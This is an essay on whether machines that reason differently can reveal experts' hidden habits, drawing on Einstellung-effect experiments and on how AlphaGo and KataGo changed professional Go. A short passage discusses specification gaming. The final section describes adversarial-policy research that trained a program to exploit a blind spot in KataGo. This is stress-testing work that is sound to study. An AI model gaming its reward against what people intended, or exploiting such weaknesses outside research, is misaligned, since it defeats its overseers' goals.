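# Can machines that reason differently expose human assumptions? The case for and against

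## The argument for and the argument against

People who work on one kind of problem for years come to share ways of attacking it. They learn which first steps to consider, which ideas to skip, and roughly what a good answer looks like. Most of this is knowledge that saves a great deal of time, but some of it consists of unexamined assumptions, which are beliefs or habits that people have stopped testing. Computer programs now outplay every human at chess and Go, and they have begun to settle mathematical questions that had been open for decades. Their success has revived an older idea, that a thinker without the experts' habits might find solutions the experts would never have tried, and might show them in the process what they had been taking for granted.

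The stock example is the 37th move of a Go game in 2016, which the program AlphaGo played and which professionals would have ruled out. It's a good story. How good an argument it makes depends on what one takes it to show, and the optimistic case is easier to examine with its steps written out:

1. Experts in a field share habits that keep them from considering some good solutions.
2. Some machines do not share those habits.
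3. When such a machine finds a solution outside the habit, its result shows people which habit was at fault.
4. People can tell that the result is better than what they had.
5. People can take it up, meaning that they can learn from it and use it in their own work.

The opposing view usually grants the first two steps and attacks the other three. If a program wins a game with an odd move, that shows the move can be part of a win, but not which of a player's beliefs about such positions was false, or whether any of them was. The move may have been slightly worse than the usual one, and the program strong enough to win anyway. It is also hard to tell that a result is better, because experts judge new ideas with the habits in question, so an answer that breaks those habits will look to them like a mistake, and quite often it will be one. Opacity makes it hard to learn from the result, because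 people normally learn from reasons, and they cannot follow the steps of an opaque process even when they can see its results.

This objection is strong because the more a machine's reasoning differs from a person's, the more likely it is to escape the person's habits, but the harder it is for the person to follow. All five steps therefore have to hold in the same case. Finding one case in which a machine lacked a human habit and another in which people learned from a machine is not enough. Each case has to be examined for what people had assumed, how the machine got past that assumption, how anyone checked the result, whether it was better, and what people learned.

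### The evidence that the habits exist

The claim about experts' habits has laboratory evidence behind it, some of it more than eighty years old. In 1942 the American psychologist Abraham Luchins gave volunteers a series of puzzles about water jars. Bilalić and McLeod (2014), in *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones*, go through two of them. In the first, three unmarked jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the task is to measure out exactly 100. The way to do it is to fill the 127-unit jar, pour off enough to fill the 21-unit jar, which leaves 106, and then fill the 3-unit jar from it twice. With the jars labelled A, B and C in order:

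B − A − 2C = 127 − 21 − 2 × 3 = 100

Luchins's volunteers solved several more problems with the same recipe. Then he gave them jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and asked for 20. Many people kept using the recipe, which still works (49 − 23 − 2 × 3 = 20), even though 23 − 3 also gives 20 and takes a single pouring.

*Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) gives the figures for Luchins's experiment. On problems that allowed both methods, over 80% of the participants missed the short one. Luchins also set a problem that only the short method could solve, and 64% failed it, compared with 5% of a control group that had skipped the practice problems. The problem itself was easy, and the difficulty came from what people had learned a few minutes before. A familiar solution tends to keep people from seeing a better one, which psychologists call the Einstellung effect, after a German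 word for a mental set.

Practice makes it worse. Luchins had said in passing that the number of practice problems beyond the first made no difference, but he had no systematic data on the point, and Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, went and collected some. They gave 81 undergraduates anywhere from zero to 40 practice problems. With none, 76% of the students used the short method on both of the first two test problems. After a single practice problem the share was already down to 22%, and after 40 it was 7%. (These students were less stuck than Luchins's. Across all the groups 83% solved the problem that only the short method could solve, though among those with 40 practice problems the figure was 43%.)

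According to Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022), when Luchins told people in the original experiments "Don't be blind", more than half of them found the shorter method. He didn't tell them what the method was, and much of what helped them was learning that there was something to look for. A machine's result might help people in the same way, even if nobody understands how the machine reached it.

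The chess study by Bilalić and colleagues carries more weight because it tested skilled players, not undergraduates who had practised on forty water-jar problems. The researchers showed 34 strong players a position in which White can force checkmate in two ways. One is the "smothered mate", a five-move sequence that every trained player knows, in which White gives up the queen to lure an enemy piece onto the king's only escape square. The other takes three moves and is less familiar. The players had to find the shortest win while thinking aloud, with no time limit. Those who missed the three-move mate then saw a nearly identical position, with one black bishop moved so that the smothered mate no longer worked. Another 24 weaker players saw only this second position.

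| Players | Found the short mate, familiar mate available | Found the short mate, familiar mate removed |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters (6) | 100% | – |
| International masters (6) | 50% | 100% |
| Masters (11) | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate masters (11) | 0% | 100% |
| Class A (8) | – | 63% |
| Class B (8) | – | 13% |
| Class C (8) | – | 0% |

Class C players are average among people with a chess rating. Candidate masters are about three standard deviations better, enough that a Class C player has practically no chance of beating one. Yet when the smothered mate was available, candidate masters did no better than Class C players did when it wasn't. Masters fell to about the level of Class B players, and international masters to about Class A. In each case, the familiar solution lowered performance by roughly three standard deviations of skill. Every one of these players found the short mate once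 the bishop had moved, so ignorance can't explain why they missed it before.

The researchers also showed both solutions to twelve other experts and asked them to guess the results. The experts guessed that 74% of masters and 59% of candidate masters would find the short mate, but only 18% and 0% did. One said that "No Master would miss" it. So when a field's leading experts feel sure that they are not overlooking anything simple, their confidence is weak evidence that they are right.

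A second experiment used five more ordinary positions, and players had five minutes to find the best move. One position was easy enough that every expert found the best move despite the familiar one. On the other four, the drop was again about three standard deviations. The third experiment comes closest to showing an unexamined assumption. Twelve players, all specialists in one particular opening, saw three positions in turn. In the first, a standard plan works. In the second, a bishop stands on a different square and the plan fails, as the specialists knew. In the third, the bishop is still on the bad square, but a knight has moved too, and the plan works again. Four of the five grandmasters found it. None of the other seven players did, and most of them mentioned the right plan but rejected it because they were still applying a rule they had learned in positions where it was true, though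 the reason for it no longer held.

People can miss a better solution even when they believe they are looking for one. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) tracked chess players' eyes in a companion study, *Why good thoughts block better ones*. After finding one solution, the players reported that they were searching for a better one, but their gaze kept returning to the squares that mattered for the first. According to Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010), in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, a familiar pattern brings a known method to mind, the method directs the eyes to whatever is relevant to it, and what the eyes then pick up confirms the method. They also point out that people could hardly do without this mechanism, because they would have to approach every situation as if for the first time.

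These experiments support only limited conclusions. The strongest players were the least affected, so the popular conclusion that expertise makes people rigid is wrong. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, confirmed the pattern in players' eye movements but found that all the experts avoided the familiar move when it was an outright blunder. The effect does harm where the familiar method works well enough that nobody has a reason to look again. If the optimistic argument is right, machines should therefore be most useful in fields with a respectable standard method, not in fields in open crisis.

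The larger gap is between one player and a whole profession. In the first chess experiment, players who failed had typically spent eight or nine seconds looking for a shorter solution, and the experimenter already knew the answer. Thousands of mathematicians may spend decades on a question, with strong incentives to find what the others missed. The Einstellung effect could well be powerful in individuals but disappear in a community.

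There is some evidence, though less of it, that it doesn't disappear. *Overcoming the Shadow of Expertise* (2019), a review of research on expert inflexibility, describes experiments in which new tax rules made experienced practitioners perform worse, while introductory students learned the rules quickly. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (2026) describes a habit that nearly everyone seems to learn in school. Given a statistical problem in whole numbers (so many people out of a thousand), many participants converted the numbers back into probabilities, which are harder to work with, and so lost the benefit of the easier format.

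The most relevant work studies where scientists choose to look. *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence* (2023) observes that researchers cluster within fields, so a discovery that links two concepts must wait for someone whose background covers both. The system in that study predicts where researchers are likely to go and avoids those areas, looking instead for pairs of concepts that seem scientifically relevant but that no one is in a position to connect. An earlier version, *Accelerating science with human versus alien artificial intelligences* (2021), reports that the hypotheses it found this way showed no loss of scientific and technological promise. Signs of promise are not confirmed discoveries, but they should have been weaker if researchers had passed over those areas because they had little to offer.

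### Three senses of "reasons differently"

The step about machines lacking these habits needs some background. Most of the systems in question are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a great many numbers adjusted during training, rather than on rules a programmer wrote. What a network does therefore depends heavily on its training data.

One way to train a program is reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error. The program acts, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to higher scores. In self-play, a form of reinforcement learning, the program improves by playing games against itself, so its opponent gets stronger at the same rate and no human games are needed. A large language model, by contrast, is a neural network trained to predict and produce text from a vast body of text, nearly all of which comes from people. Many current language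 models also write a chain of thought, the intermediate text before the answer, and developers can use reinforcement learning to reward chains that end in correct answers.

"The machine reasons differently" covers at least three claims, and switching between them causes much confusion.

Reasoning differently can mean that the machine learned from *different material*. A Go program that trains purely by self-play has never seen a professional game, so it can't have picked up the professionals' taste from their games. A language model has read an enormous amount of what experts wrote, so it very likely shares many of their habits. Mixed cases are common. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) reports that AlphaProof, a DeepMind program for proving theorems, began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more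 of its own. Formal proofs are written in full logical detail, so that a computer can check every step.

Reasoning differently can mean following a different process. The steps between question and answer may have no counterpart in human thought, even if the machine learned from human material. Silver and Sutton think it very unlikely that human language is the best medium for reasoning, and they expect self-taught systems to find more efficient ones, perhaps made of continuous quantities rather than words.

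Reasoning differently can also mean only that the machine has more *breadth or patience*. It tries the same kinds of steps a person would, but it tries far more of them, draws on more fields, or keeps going after repeated failures. A search that skips nothing will include the options people habitually skip, even if it has no originality.

The distinction between these senses matters because opacity is a much greater worry when a machine uses a different process than when it is only more patient. A person could have taken each step of a patient machine's solution, so following it afterwards may be merely tedious. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) draws a similar line between two kinds of "alien" intelligence. A "cultural alien" combines experience and literature that no living scientist has combined, and its hypotheses are unfamiliar but understandable. A "cognitive alien"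 would make predictions that no human scientist could understand or represent. The crowd-avoiding systems are cultural aliens, and most of the hope that people will learn from machines depends on there being plenty for such systems to find before anyone needs cognitive aliens.

One system can differ in several of these ways at once, so it can take some work to tell which one produced a result. If a language model solves a problem that specialists had failed to solve, it may have reasoned in an unfamiliar way, or it may have known a theorem from a neighbouring field and tried it.

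### What the advocates say

The philosophical core of the optimistic argument predates the machines. In *Against Method* (1975), an attack on the idea that science has a fixed method, Paul Feyerabend asks how anyone could examine an assumption that they use all the time. For example, people say that a table "is brown" in good light and "seems brown" in bad light. They are assuming that the senses show the world as it is under normal conditions, and that light carries a true picture from the table to the eye. Hardly anyone is aware of making these assumptions, and examining them directly doesn't help, because the examination relies on them too. "Prejudices are found by contrast, not by analysis", he writes, and the contrast has to come from a rival set of assumptions that clashes with the accepted one.

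His historical case is Galileo. Aristotelians argued that the earth must stand still because a stone dropped from a tower lands at its foot, whereas on a moving earth the tower would have left the stone behind. The observation was accurate, but it contained a hidden assumption that a motion shared by the stone and the tower would show in the stone's fall. It took a rival view, in which only relative motion shows, to expose that assumption.

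He also has an answer to the practical objection, which is that theories should change when facts go against them and that inventing rivals before then wastes everyone's time. Some facts, he replies, become visible as evidence only once a rival exists. A speck of dust in water jitters without end, and this Brownian motion contradicts the second law of thermodynamics in its older form, which left molecules out of account. Feyerabend's guess is that without the rival theory, that heat is the motion of molecules, physicists would have filed the jitter away as an oddity. (He says himself that nobody can know.)

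This is a strong reason to want alien thinkers, but it applies less neatly to machines like AlphaGo. Galileo stated his rival view in sentences, so a reader could compare it with the Aristotelian view and see where they differed. When a machine produces a move, a design or a number that conflicts with what people believed, they have to work out for themselves what the conflict is about. In Feyerabend's terms, they have the contrast without the alternative theory, and the worry is that the contrast alone may not be enough for them to find the prejudice.

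Kevin Kelly (2015), the founding executive editor of *Wired*, makes the machine version of the argument in the *Edge* essay *Call Them Artificial Aliens*. He holds that human intelligence occupies a small corner of a large space of possible minds, and that thinking machines will be valuable mainly because they think differently from people. The most important ones, he writes, will be "those that think what we can't think". He supposes that understanding quantum gravity, dark energy and dark matter will probably require such minds, and that people may have to build intermediate intelligences to help design them.

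Kelly's argument is a forecast, and his examples don't quite match it. He mentions a system that could pick one face out of some three billion, and cars that drive without a human's wandering attention. These examples show breadth and patience, but the great benefit he describes, new kinds of thought, would need a different process, and the essay gives no example of one. Kelly does acknowledge a difficulty. "It won't be easy to accept the answers from an alien intelligence", he writes, pointing to the unease mathematicians already felt about computer proofs, and he expects that dealing with such answers will take a new skill. Although Kelly is an optimist, he shares the opposing view's concern about judging and adopting results.

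David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, a co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, give the argument its most technical form. They object to training machines chiefly on human data because a system that learns to imitate human thought may adopt its "flawed assumptions". They imagine training one on the experts of the past. Five thousand years ago it might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, a thousand years ago in terms of God, three hundred years ago with Newton's mechanics and fifty years ago with quantum mechanics. There is no reason to think that today's experts are free of error. Silver and Sutton say that a system that never tests what it learned from people against the world becomes an "echo chamber" of existing human knowledge.

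The passage is persuasive about inherited error but less so about alien reasoning. People went from explaining the physical world through spirits to Newtonian mechanics without non-human help. As Silver and Sutton say, they did this by making hypotheses, running experiments and updating their principles. So the example supports letting machines test their ideas against reality, through experiments, games or proof checkers, more than it supports giving them an unfamiliar style of thought, and a system might have either without the other.

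Developers often train language models on people's ratings of their answers. Silver and Sutton call this an "impenetrable ceiling", because the system can't discover a strategy that the rater fails to appreciate. The difficulty of recognising a better result therefore also arises during training. Silver and Sutton would replace the rater's opinion with what they call grounded rewards, which are signals from the environment such as an exam result, a measured tensile strength or the level of carbon dioxide in the air. Silver has since begun to pursue the wider programme commercially. Kahn (2026) reports, in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, that Silver's start-up Ineffable Intelligence is valued at $5 billion and intends to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs.

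Measuring outcomes largely answers the worry about telling whether a result is better, provided the measurement is trustworthy. In a game, for example, people can count who won even if they dislike the moves. Where no trustworthy measurement exists, the difficulty is choosing one, because a system can raise its score in a way that defeats what people wanted, a failure known as specification gaming. Silver and Sutton acknowledge this problem and propose using users' feedback to adjust the reward during training, with "no guarantee of perfect alignment". This brings back human judgement, but users would judge consequences they have experienced, whereas raters had only proposals to judge.

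However, a measurement doesn't show which habit was at fault, and nobody learns anything from it. Silver and Sutton discuss this problem only briefly. They acknowledge that moving away from human data and human ways of thinking may make AI systems "harder to interpret", then turn to the safety benefits they expect from learning by experience. Their evidence that people can still learn from such systems is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by self-play and whose new strategies, they write, changed how people play both games.

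## Go: moves that professionals had ruled out

Go is a good test of whether people can learn from programs that outplay them, because archives hold the moves of professional games going back many decades.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones don't move once they are placed, but a player captures enemy stones by filling every empty point next to them. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins, and White gets a few extra points for going second. A typical position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so neither a person nor a computer can work through all the possibilities.

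Go players rely on judgement, much of it about how to trade territory against influence. Territory is area that a player has more or less fenced off. Influence is the effect that stones have on the open space around them, which may become territory later or help in a fight. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) cites a saying among players that the fourth line from the edge brings influence, the third territory, and the second only defeat.

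### How AlphaGo came to play move 37

AlphaGo's training began with human games, so it was not free of human habits. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015. The program that faced Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, five months later worked in much the same way. DeepMind first trained a neural network on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict which move a strong human player would choose. On positions it had not seen, the network picked the actual move 57% of the time. A copy of this network then improved through self-play until it beat the original in more than 80% of games. Finally, DeepMind took one position from each of 30 million games that the improved copy had played against itself, and used them to train another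 network to estimate who would win from a position alone.

During a game, AlphaGo combined these networks in a search. It played out a large number of imaginary continuations, and at each step it followed the move with the highest total of

Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N)

Q is the average result of the continuations searched so far that include the move. These results come partly from the network that judges positions and partly from quick simulated games played to the end. P is the probability that the network trained on human games gives the move, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. When the search stops, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often.

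Suppose the human-trained network gives an obvious move a probability of 30% and a strange one 0.01%. At first, the search almost always visits the obvious move. But each visit shrinks that move's bonus, and after about 3,000 visits it is down to 0.3 / 3,000 = 0.0001, the same as the bonus of the untried strange move. If the search then tries the strange move and the positions after it look good, the move's high Q leads to more visits, however low its P was. AlphaGo therefore used human preferences to decide where to look first, but chose its moves based on what the search found.

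The human-trained network gave the self-play network a head start, and it was also better at suggesting moves for AlphaGo. When DeepMind had the self-play network suggest them instead, AlphaGo did worse, even though that network was the stronger player on its own. Silver and colleagues presume that this is because people pick out a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one.

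AlphaGo played move 37 in the second game, on 10 March 2016. The move was a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally above an enemy stone to press it towards the edge. Players normally do this from the fourth line, against a stone on the third. AlphaGo did it from the fifth line, which lets the opponent push along the fourth and collect more territory than professionals thought worth conceding. Google DeepMind puts the chance of such a move at 1 in 10,000, an estimate from the network trained on human games. A viewer recalls in the online discussion *What was so great about Move 37* that Michael Redmond, the professional commenting on the broadcast, placed the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it elsewhere, apparently assuming that someone had entered the move wrongly.

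Move 37, the shoulder hit, makes more sense together with the moves before it, two of which had also broken professionals' rules. The Go author Anders Kierulf went through them on the day of the game in *AlphaGo Don't Care* (2016). At move 13, he points out, AlphaGo turned to the top of the board when professionals would always have extended at the bottom first. Move 15 was a small threat that players usually save until much later, and never make without that extension. Move 29 added to the plan, and move 37 made it work, leaving AlphaGo with ten points of territory in the area.

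Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, calls Move 37 decisive in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), and says that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. David Wu, the main developer of KataGo, a free program now far stronger than any human player, disagrees. In *What was so great about Move 37*, he writes that modern programs' estimate of the game hardly changes around that point, that Lee's reply was fine, and that both players had other moves about equally good. However, KataGo's analysis in AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) does choose the same move, after making one other exchange first.

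So move 37 was roughly as good as the alternatives. That is less impressive than the legend suggests, but it's enough to refute a rule that excluded the move. Wu's figure for a recent KataGo network shows how far off the rule was. That network, which learned from self-play, gives the move a probability of about 25% before any search, while the human-trained network gave it 0.01%. KataGo's network is also years newer, but a factor of 2,500 is hard to attribute to better engineering alone.

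Wu doubts that anyone can explain the move in words. He says the variations that follow it are simple, but it is hard to judge whether the resulting shapes will be worth having over the next 50 to 100 moves. Professionals in 2016 lacked the intuition that such an exchange could be good. If they have it now, they probably got it from practice with programs rather than from any reason they could state. Move 37 therefore exposed a false belief but gave people little to replace it with.

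Humans can find this kind of move too. In game four Lee played move 78, which DeepMind gives the same figure, 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo made a mistake on the next move, and Lee won.

### The early 3-3 invasion

The opening provides a better example of an exposed assumption. Players often claim a corner with a stone on the 4-4 point, four lines in from each edge. This leaves room for the opponent to invade underneath it, at the 3-3 point. A well-known textbook sequence gave the invader a secure group in the corner and the defender a solid wall facing the rest of the board.

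Players also avoided invading the corner early. The invader gains a few points there but gives the opponent a wall. Players thought this was a bad trade while the board was nearly empty, because the wall could influence so much of it. They saved the invasion for later, when the wall would be less useful.

AlphaGo invaded the corner early and left out part of the textbook sequence. The omitted exchanges make the corner slightly safer, but each one also leads the defender to add a stone that strengthens the wall. Baker and Fan explain that without these exchanges the invader can still escape along the side or finish the sequence later, so it isn't in real danger, and the defender gains only moderate influence.

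The old reasoning about walls was sound, and the full sequence did create "too much influence." But players wrongly judged the first move by the sequence that people always played after it. The chess specialists tested by Bilalić and colleagues made a similar mistake when they rejected a good plan because of a rule whose reason no longer applied.

People could also put this lesson into words. In *Go Lives*, Nate Morse, an American Go teacher whom Lantz interviewed in August 2026, says programs taught players that they can break off any known pattern early when something else on the board matters more. A player can use that idea in positions that no program has shown them. Professionals took up the invasion quickly. At least one had tried it in an official game by April 2017, and the following month Ke Jie, then the world's top player, opened a game against AlphaGo by placing a stone directly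 on a 3-3 point. Google's *AlphaGo's next move* describes the placement as rare among players and a favourite of the program.

### What a program without human games rediscovered

The version of AlphaGo that invaded early had first learned from human games, and Baker and Fan write that it usually followed the standard corner sequences. Later in 2017, DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which was given only the rules, began by playing at random, and learned only from games against itself.

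During its training, this program found several of the corner sequences that professionals use, though it went on to favour variants that people had not known. It learned in an odd order by human standards, mastering ladders late, although beginners meet these zigzag chases across the board in their first lessons. Still, centuries of human play and a short period of machine play from nothing produced many of the same habits. This is fairly strong evidence that those habits were good ones, since the program's play should have ended up unrecognisable if professional Go had been mostly prejudice.

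*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compared professional moves from 1950 to 2021 with KataGo's choices in the same positions. About 40% of the moves were identical, even though Go offers a couple of hundred options at each turn. Most of the games were played before any strong Go program existed.

Training on human material did not limit AlphaGo to human choices. The forum discussion *O Meien on AlphaGo* describes a position where human players are generally reluctant to approach a particular corner. AlphaGo approached it anyway, and so does a later program that learned entirely by self-play. Silver and Sutton reasonably worry that a machine will inherit its teachers' flawed assumptions, but in this case search and the goal of winning were enough to overcome some of them.

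People also misread some of the differences between human and machine play. When AlphaGo was ahead, it often made moves that looked lazy, because it was maximising its chance of winning regardless of the margin. Frank Lantz, who interviewed Morse, says he took this for a deep insight, that players had been counting points when they should have been thinking about the probability of winning. Morse answers that he would happily use a win probability if he could work one out in his head, but he can't, and counting points is the easiest way to find out who is ahead. KataGo, which came later, includes points in its decisions and doesn't play slack moves. So counting points, which had looked like a human blind spot, was a sensible method for a player with a human brain.

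### What professionals learned

Shin and colleagues measured how human play changed across 5.8 million decisions from the first 60 moves of each professional game in their archive. For every position, they had KataGo choose a move and compared that move's estimated chance of winning with the human move's. If KataGo's move has a 52% chance and the player's has 49%, the player's move scores 100 − 3 = 97. The calculation took 10,000 simulated continuations per decision, or 58 billion in all.

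Quality changed comparatively little for 66 years. It then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo beat Lee and strong programs became available.

The researchers also recorded the first move in each game that produced a sequence no earlier game in the archive contained. One would expect this novel move to come later every year, as the archive fills up, and for decades it did. After 2016–17 players began to leave the known paths sooner. The paper's regression, which allows for differences between players and between stages of the game, gives average quality in percentage points of winning chance. Here the baseline is an ordinary move before the change:

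| | Before strong programs | After |
|---|---|---|
| First novel move of a game | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

Novel moves used to be about 0.6 points worse than other moves on average, and afterwards they were about 0.1 points worse. The paper's title credits AI with improving decisions "by increasing novelty", and novel moves did improve the most. But these figures support a more modest finding, that novel moves are now only slightly worse than the rest. Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the improvement.

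Choi, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?*, analysed 750,990 moves by 1,242 professionals from 2015 to 2019. They compared moves made before and after February 2017, when Leela became the first strong program that players could use at home. Before that date, the average professional move gave up 2.47 percentage points of winning chance compared with the program's choice. Afterwards, the gap was about 0.76 points smaller, a reduction of 30.5%.

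Much of the gain came from avoiding bad moves. Professionals made 0.15 to 0.50 fewer errors per game that lost ten points or more, and their worst mistake in a game lost four to seven fewer points. The improvement was largest early in the game and among younger players. Choi and colleagues did not observe who trained with a program or for how long, so the age difference is useful indirect evidence that the programs caused the improvement. An unrelated cause would be less likely to help mainly the players most open to new software.

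Some writers have claimed much more than this. The essayist Karlsson wrote that after a few years the weakest professionals were better than the strongest had been before AI, and a reader replied that he had misread the graph. The average gap narrowed by less than a third, which doesn't establish Karlsson's claim.

### Remembering and judging

Both studies use a program to evaluate moves, so a player who simply memorises a program's moves will score well. Professionals play without a computer, so the improvement was in their own play. Choi and colleagues stress this, contrasting it with using a calculator, which improves people's answers but may weaken their arithmetic. However, a player's own play includes any openings they have memorised.

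Shin and colleagues therefore looked for improvement where memory shouldn't help. They excluded every move that matched KataGo's first choice, and the remaining 60% had improved in much the same way. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that no earlier game contained, yet the quality of moves 21 to 50 had also improved. So had replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would have run out.

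They ran a similar check on novelty. A move that looks new in the human archive might be one the player saw on a computer at home, so the researchers added 600,000 moves from games between programs, dated just before the change. Sequences copied from those games would no longer count as original, but the trend stayed almost the same.

These tests rule out reciting a game from the first stone, but they are less able to rule out copying short sequences. A player can reproduce AlphaGo's version of the 3-3 invasion in one corner of a position that is otherwise new. Disagreeing with KataGo doesn't prove independence either, because professionals have trained with several programs, and a move that isn't KataGo's first choice may be another program's. Players still need judgement to see where a copied sequence fits, and the most plausible reading is that they both copied and thought for themselves.

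In what he calls "the boring answer," Wu guesses that players improved more from rapid, consistent feedback on their errors than from any big strategic idea. Small advantages in the opening matter a great deal between top programs, but later mistakes outweigh them in human games. The fall in serious errors fits his guess.

AlphaGo may also have influenced players in a simpler way, by encouraging them to consider more moves, including ones that no program has recommended. Zhou Ruiyang, a former world champion, told DeepMind that AlphaGo made players feel freer and that "no move is impossible to play anymore". Similarly, Luchins's volunteers did better at the water-jar puzzles after a warning that gave no information about the solution.

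### Sameness, and answers without reasons

By 2026, people were complaining about what Go had lost as players learned from AI. Several of these complaints trace back to one feature, which MIT Technology Review published on 27 February 2026 after reporting from the Korea Baduk Association in Seoul (baduk is the Korean name for Go). According to AI Productivity's *A Decade After AlphaGo, Professional Go Players Train by Mimicking AI Moves*, the feature found that professionals must now use AI to compete, that they train by reproducing its recommendations, and that their openings have converged. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports from the same feature that the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, matches the program's choice over 37% of the time, and that Lee Sedol believes Go was an art form that has been lost to rote imitation. Because both articles summarize the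 same feature, they count as one piece of reporting.

The 37% is close to the 40% that Shin and colleagues found for professionals since 1950. The two numbers may not be strictly comparable, since the 40% covers only the first 60 moves of a game. But if players matched a program that often before it existed, a similar rate in 2026 can't by itself show imitation.

The convergence of openings is a more serious objection, and it seems to conflict with the finding that players became more original. This may be partly because of how originality was measured, since two games can count as different sequences when only one stone is placed differently, even if they are similar in style. The data also stop in 2021, and players probably experiment most in the first years after a discovery. If everyone then settles on the moves the program rates highest, players will have replaced one set of shared habits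 with another. The new habits are better tested, but players may stop testing them, as they did the old ones, because they work.

An average player in *What was so great about Move 37* says that some corner variations have practically disappeared from amateur games, though playing them wouldn't lose anyone the game. The player says amateurs avoid them because they have heard the variations are bad, but lack the skill to see why.

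Go programs such as KataGo give a move, a chance of winning and an estimate of the score in points, but no reasons. Researchers in chess have tried to extract ideas from AlphaZero and teach them to grandmasters, but most Go players have to work out the reasons for themselves. Morse says he forms a theory, for instance that a certain move will improve his score by half a point, and then tests it on the program. If the result is minus three points, he asks himself what he missed and revises the theory. He says the method fails for people who look at the answer first, because they never form a question, and he calls it "toxic" to treat Go as an answer sheet.

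This kind of study used to require strong opponents willing to answer questions, and Morse says that an American would probably have had to move to Asia to find enough of them. Now players can use KataGo for free. The benefit may be greatest for players the old system excluded. Digital Watch, drawing on the same feature, reports that women had little access to the elite male training circles and have used AI to catch up, with several reaching the finals of major international tournaments. Choi Jeong of South Korea did so in 2022. Lee has spoken on both sides. Two years before his remarks about lost art, Lee (2024) wrote in *8 years later* that students "can learn far more" by studying games that AI has played.

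In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the best human player, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap, which Morse values at about 18 points. He lost the first game and won the other two, the last by 11.5 points. Professionals win only about one in ten of their casual online games at that handicap against FineArt, another leading program. Shin's result somewhat overstates his strength, because KataGo was running without some of the settings that make it more aggressive in handicap games. In *신진서 “AI를 이긴 것이 아니라… 격차를 줄였다는 확신*, 김 (2026) reported him saying that he had not beaten AI but felt sure he had narrowed the gap.

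In the second game, he played a long, treacherous corner sequence perfectly because he had memorised KataGo's answers. In the third, he deliberately gave up small amounts of his lead to keep the position simple, which he had not learned from any program. Morse thinks he calculated variations better than KataGo in all three games, but that the program was better at judging which of two good-looking outcomes was worth more. Wu similarly writes that professionals occasionally out-calculate the top programs in sharp fights, but that it is unheard of for one to win through better judgement over a whole game.

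## Go: a weakness in superhuman programs that people do not share

Shin Jin-seo received a two-stone handicap when he beat KataGo in July 2026. He also had five hours a game, while the program had 20 seconds a move, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Yet in early 2023 an American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, beat a KataGo-based program after giving it a nine-stone handicap. A professional with nine extra stones would beat practically any opponent, human or machine.

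Pelrine is a much weaker player than Shin. Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick* places him one level below the top amateur rank. He had learned the trick from another program, and it works because KataGo misevaluates one kind of position that people find easy.

### A program trained to beat one opponent

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave, Pelrine and colleagues, 2022) describes the attacking program's training. The program started from random play, as AlphaGo Zero had, but it played against frozen copies of KataGo, which didn't learn from the games, instead of against itself. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies, which anyone can do because KataGo is free to download. A random player would lose every game against KataGo at full strength, so the researchers began with early, weak versions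 and moved on to later ones as the attacker's results improved. The training took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

The first weakness it found was close to a technicality. A game of Go ends when both players pass. Under the computer rules that KataGo had trained with, an area doesn't count as territory while stray enemy stones remain in it, and the attacking program got KataGo to pass with such stones still on the board. This worked only when KataGo searched ahead very little or not at all. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the attack lost all of its next 1,000 games. But when they repeated the training against the patched program, they got a different attack, and this one worked even when KataGo searched deeply:

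| Continuations KataGo examined per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

More search helps KataGo, but it isn't a practical fix for the weakness. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is better than any human when it examines 128 continuations per move. Examining ten million takes over an hour per move on a high-end home computer. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost, the researchers let it examine a billion continuations, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

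The attacking program is bad at Go and loses to novices, even though it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Tony Wang, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. On a public server, it played over 2,300 games and earned a novice's ranking.

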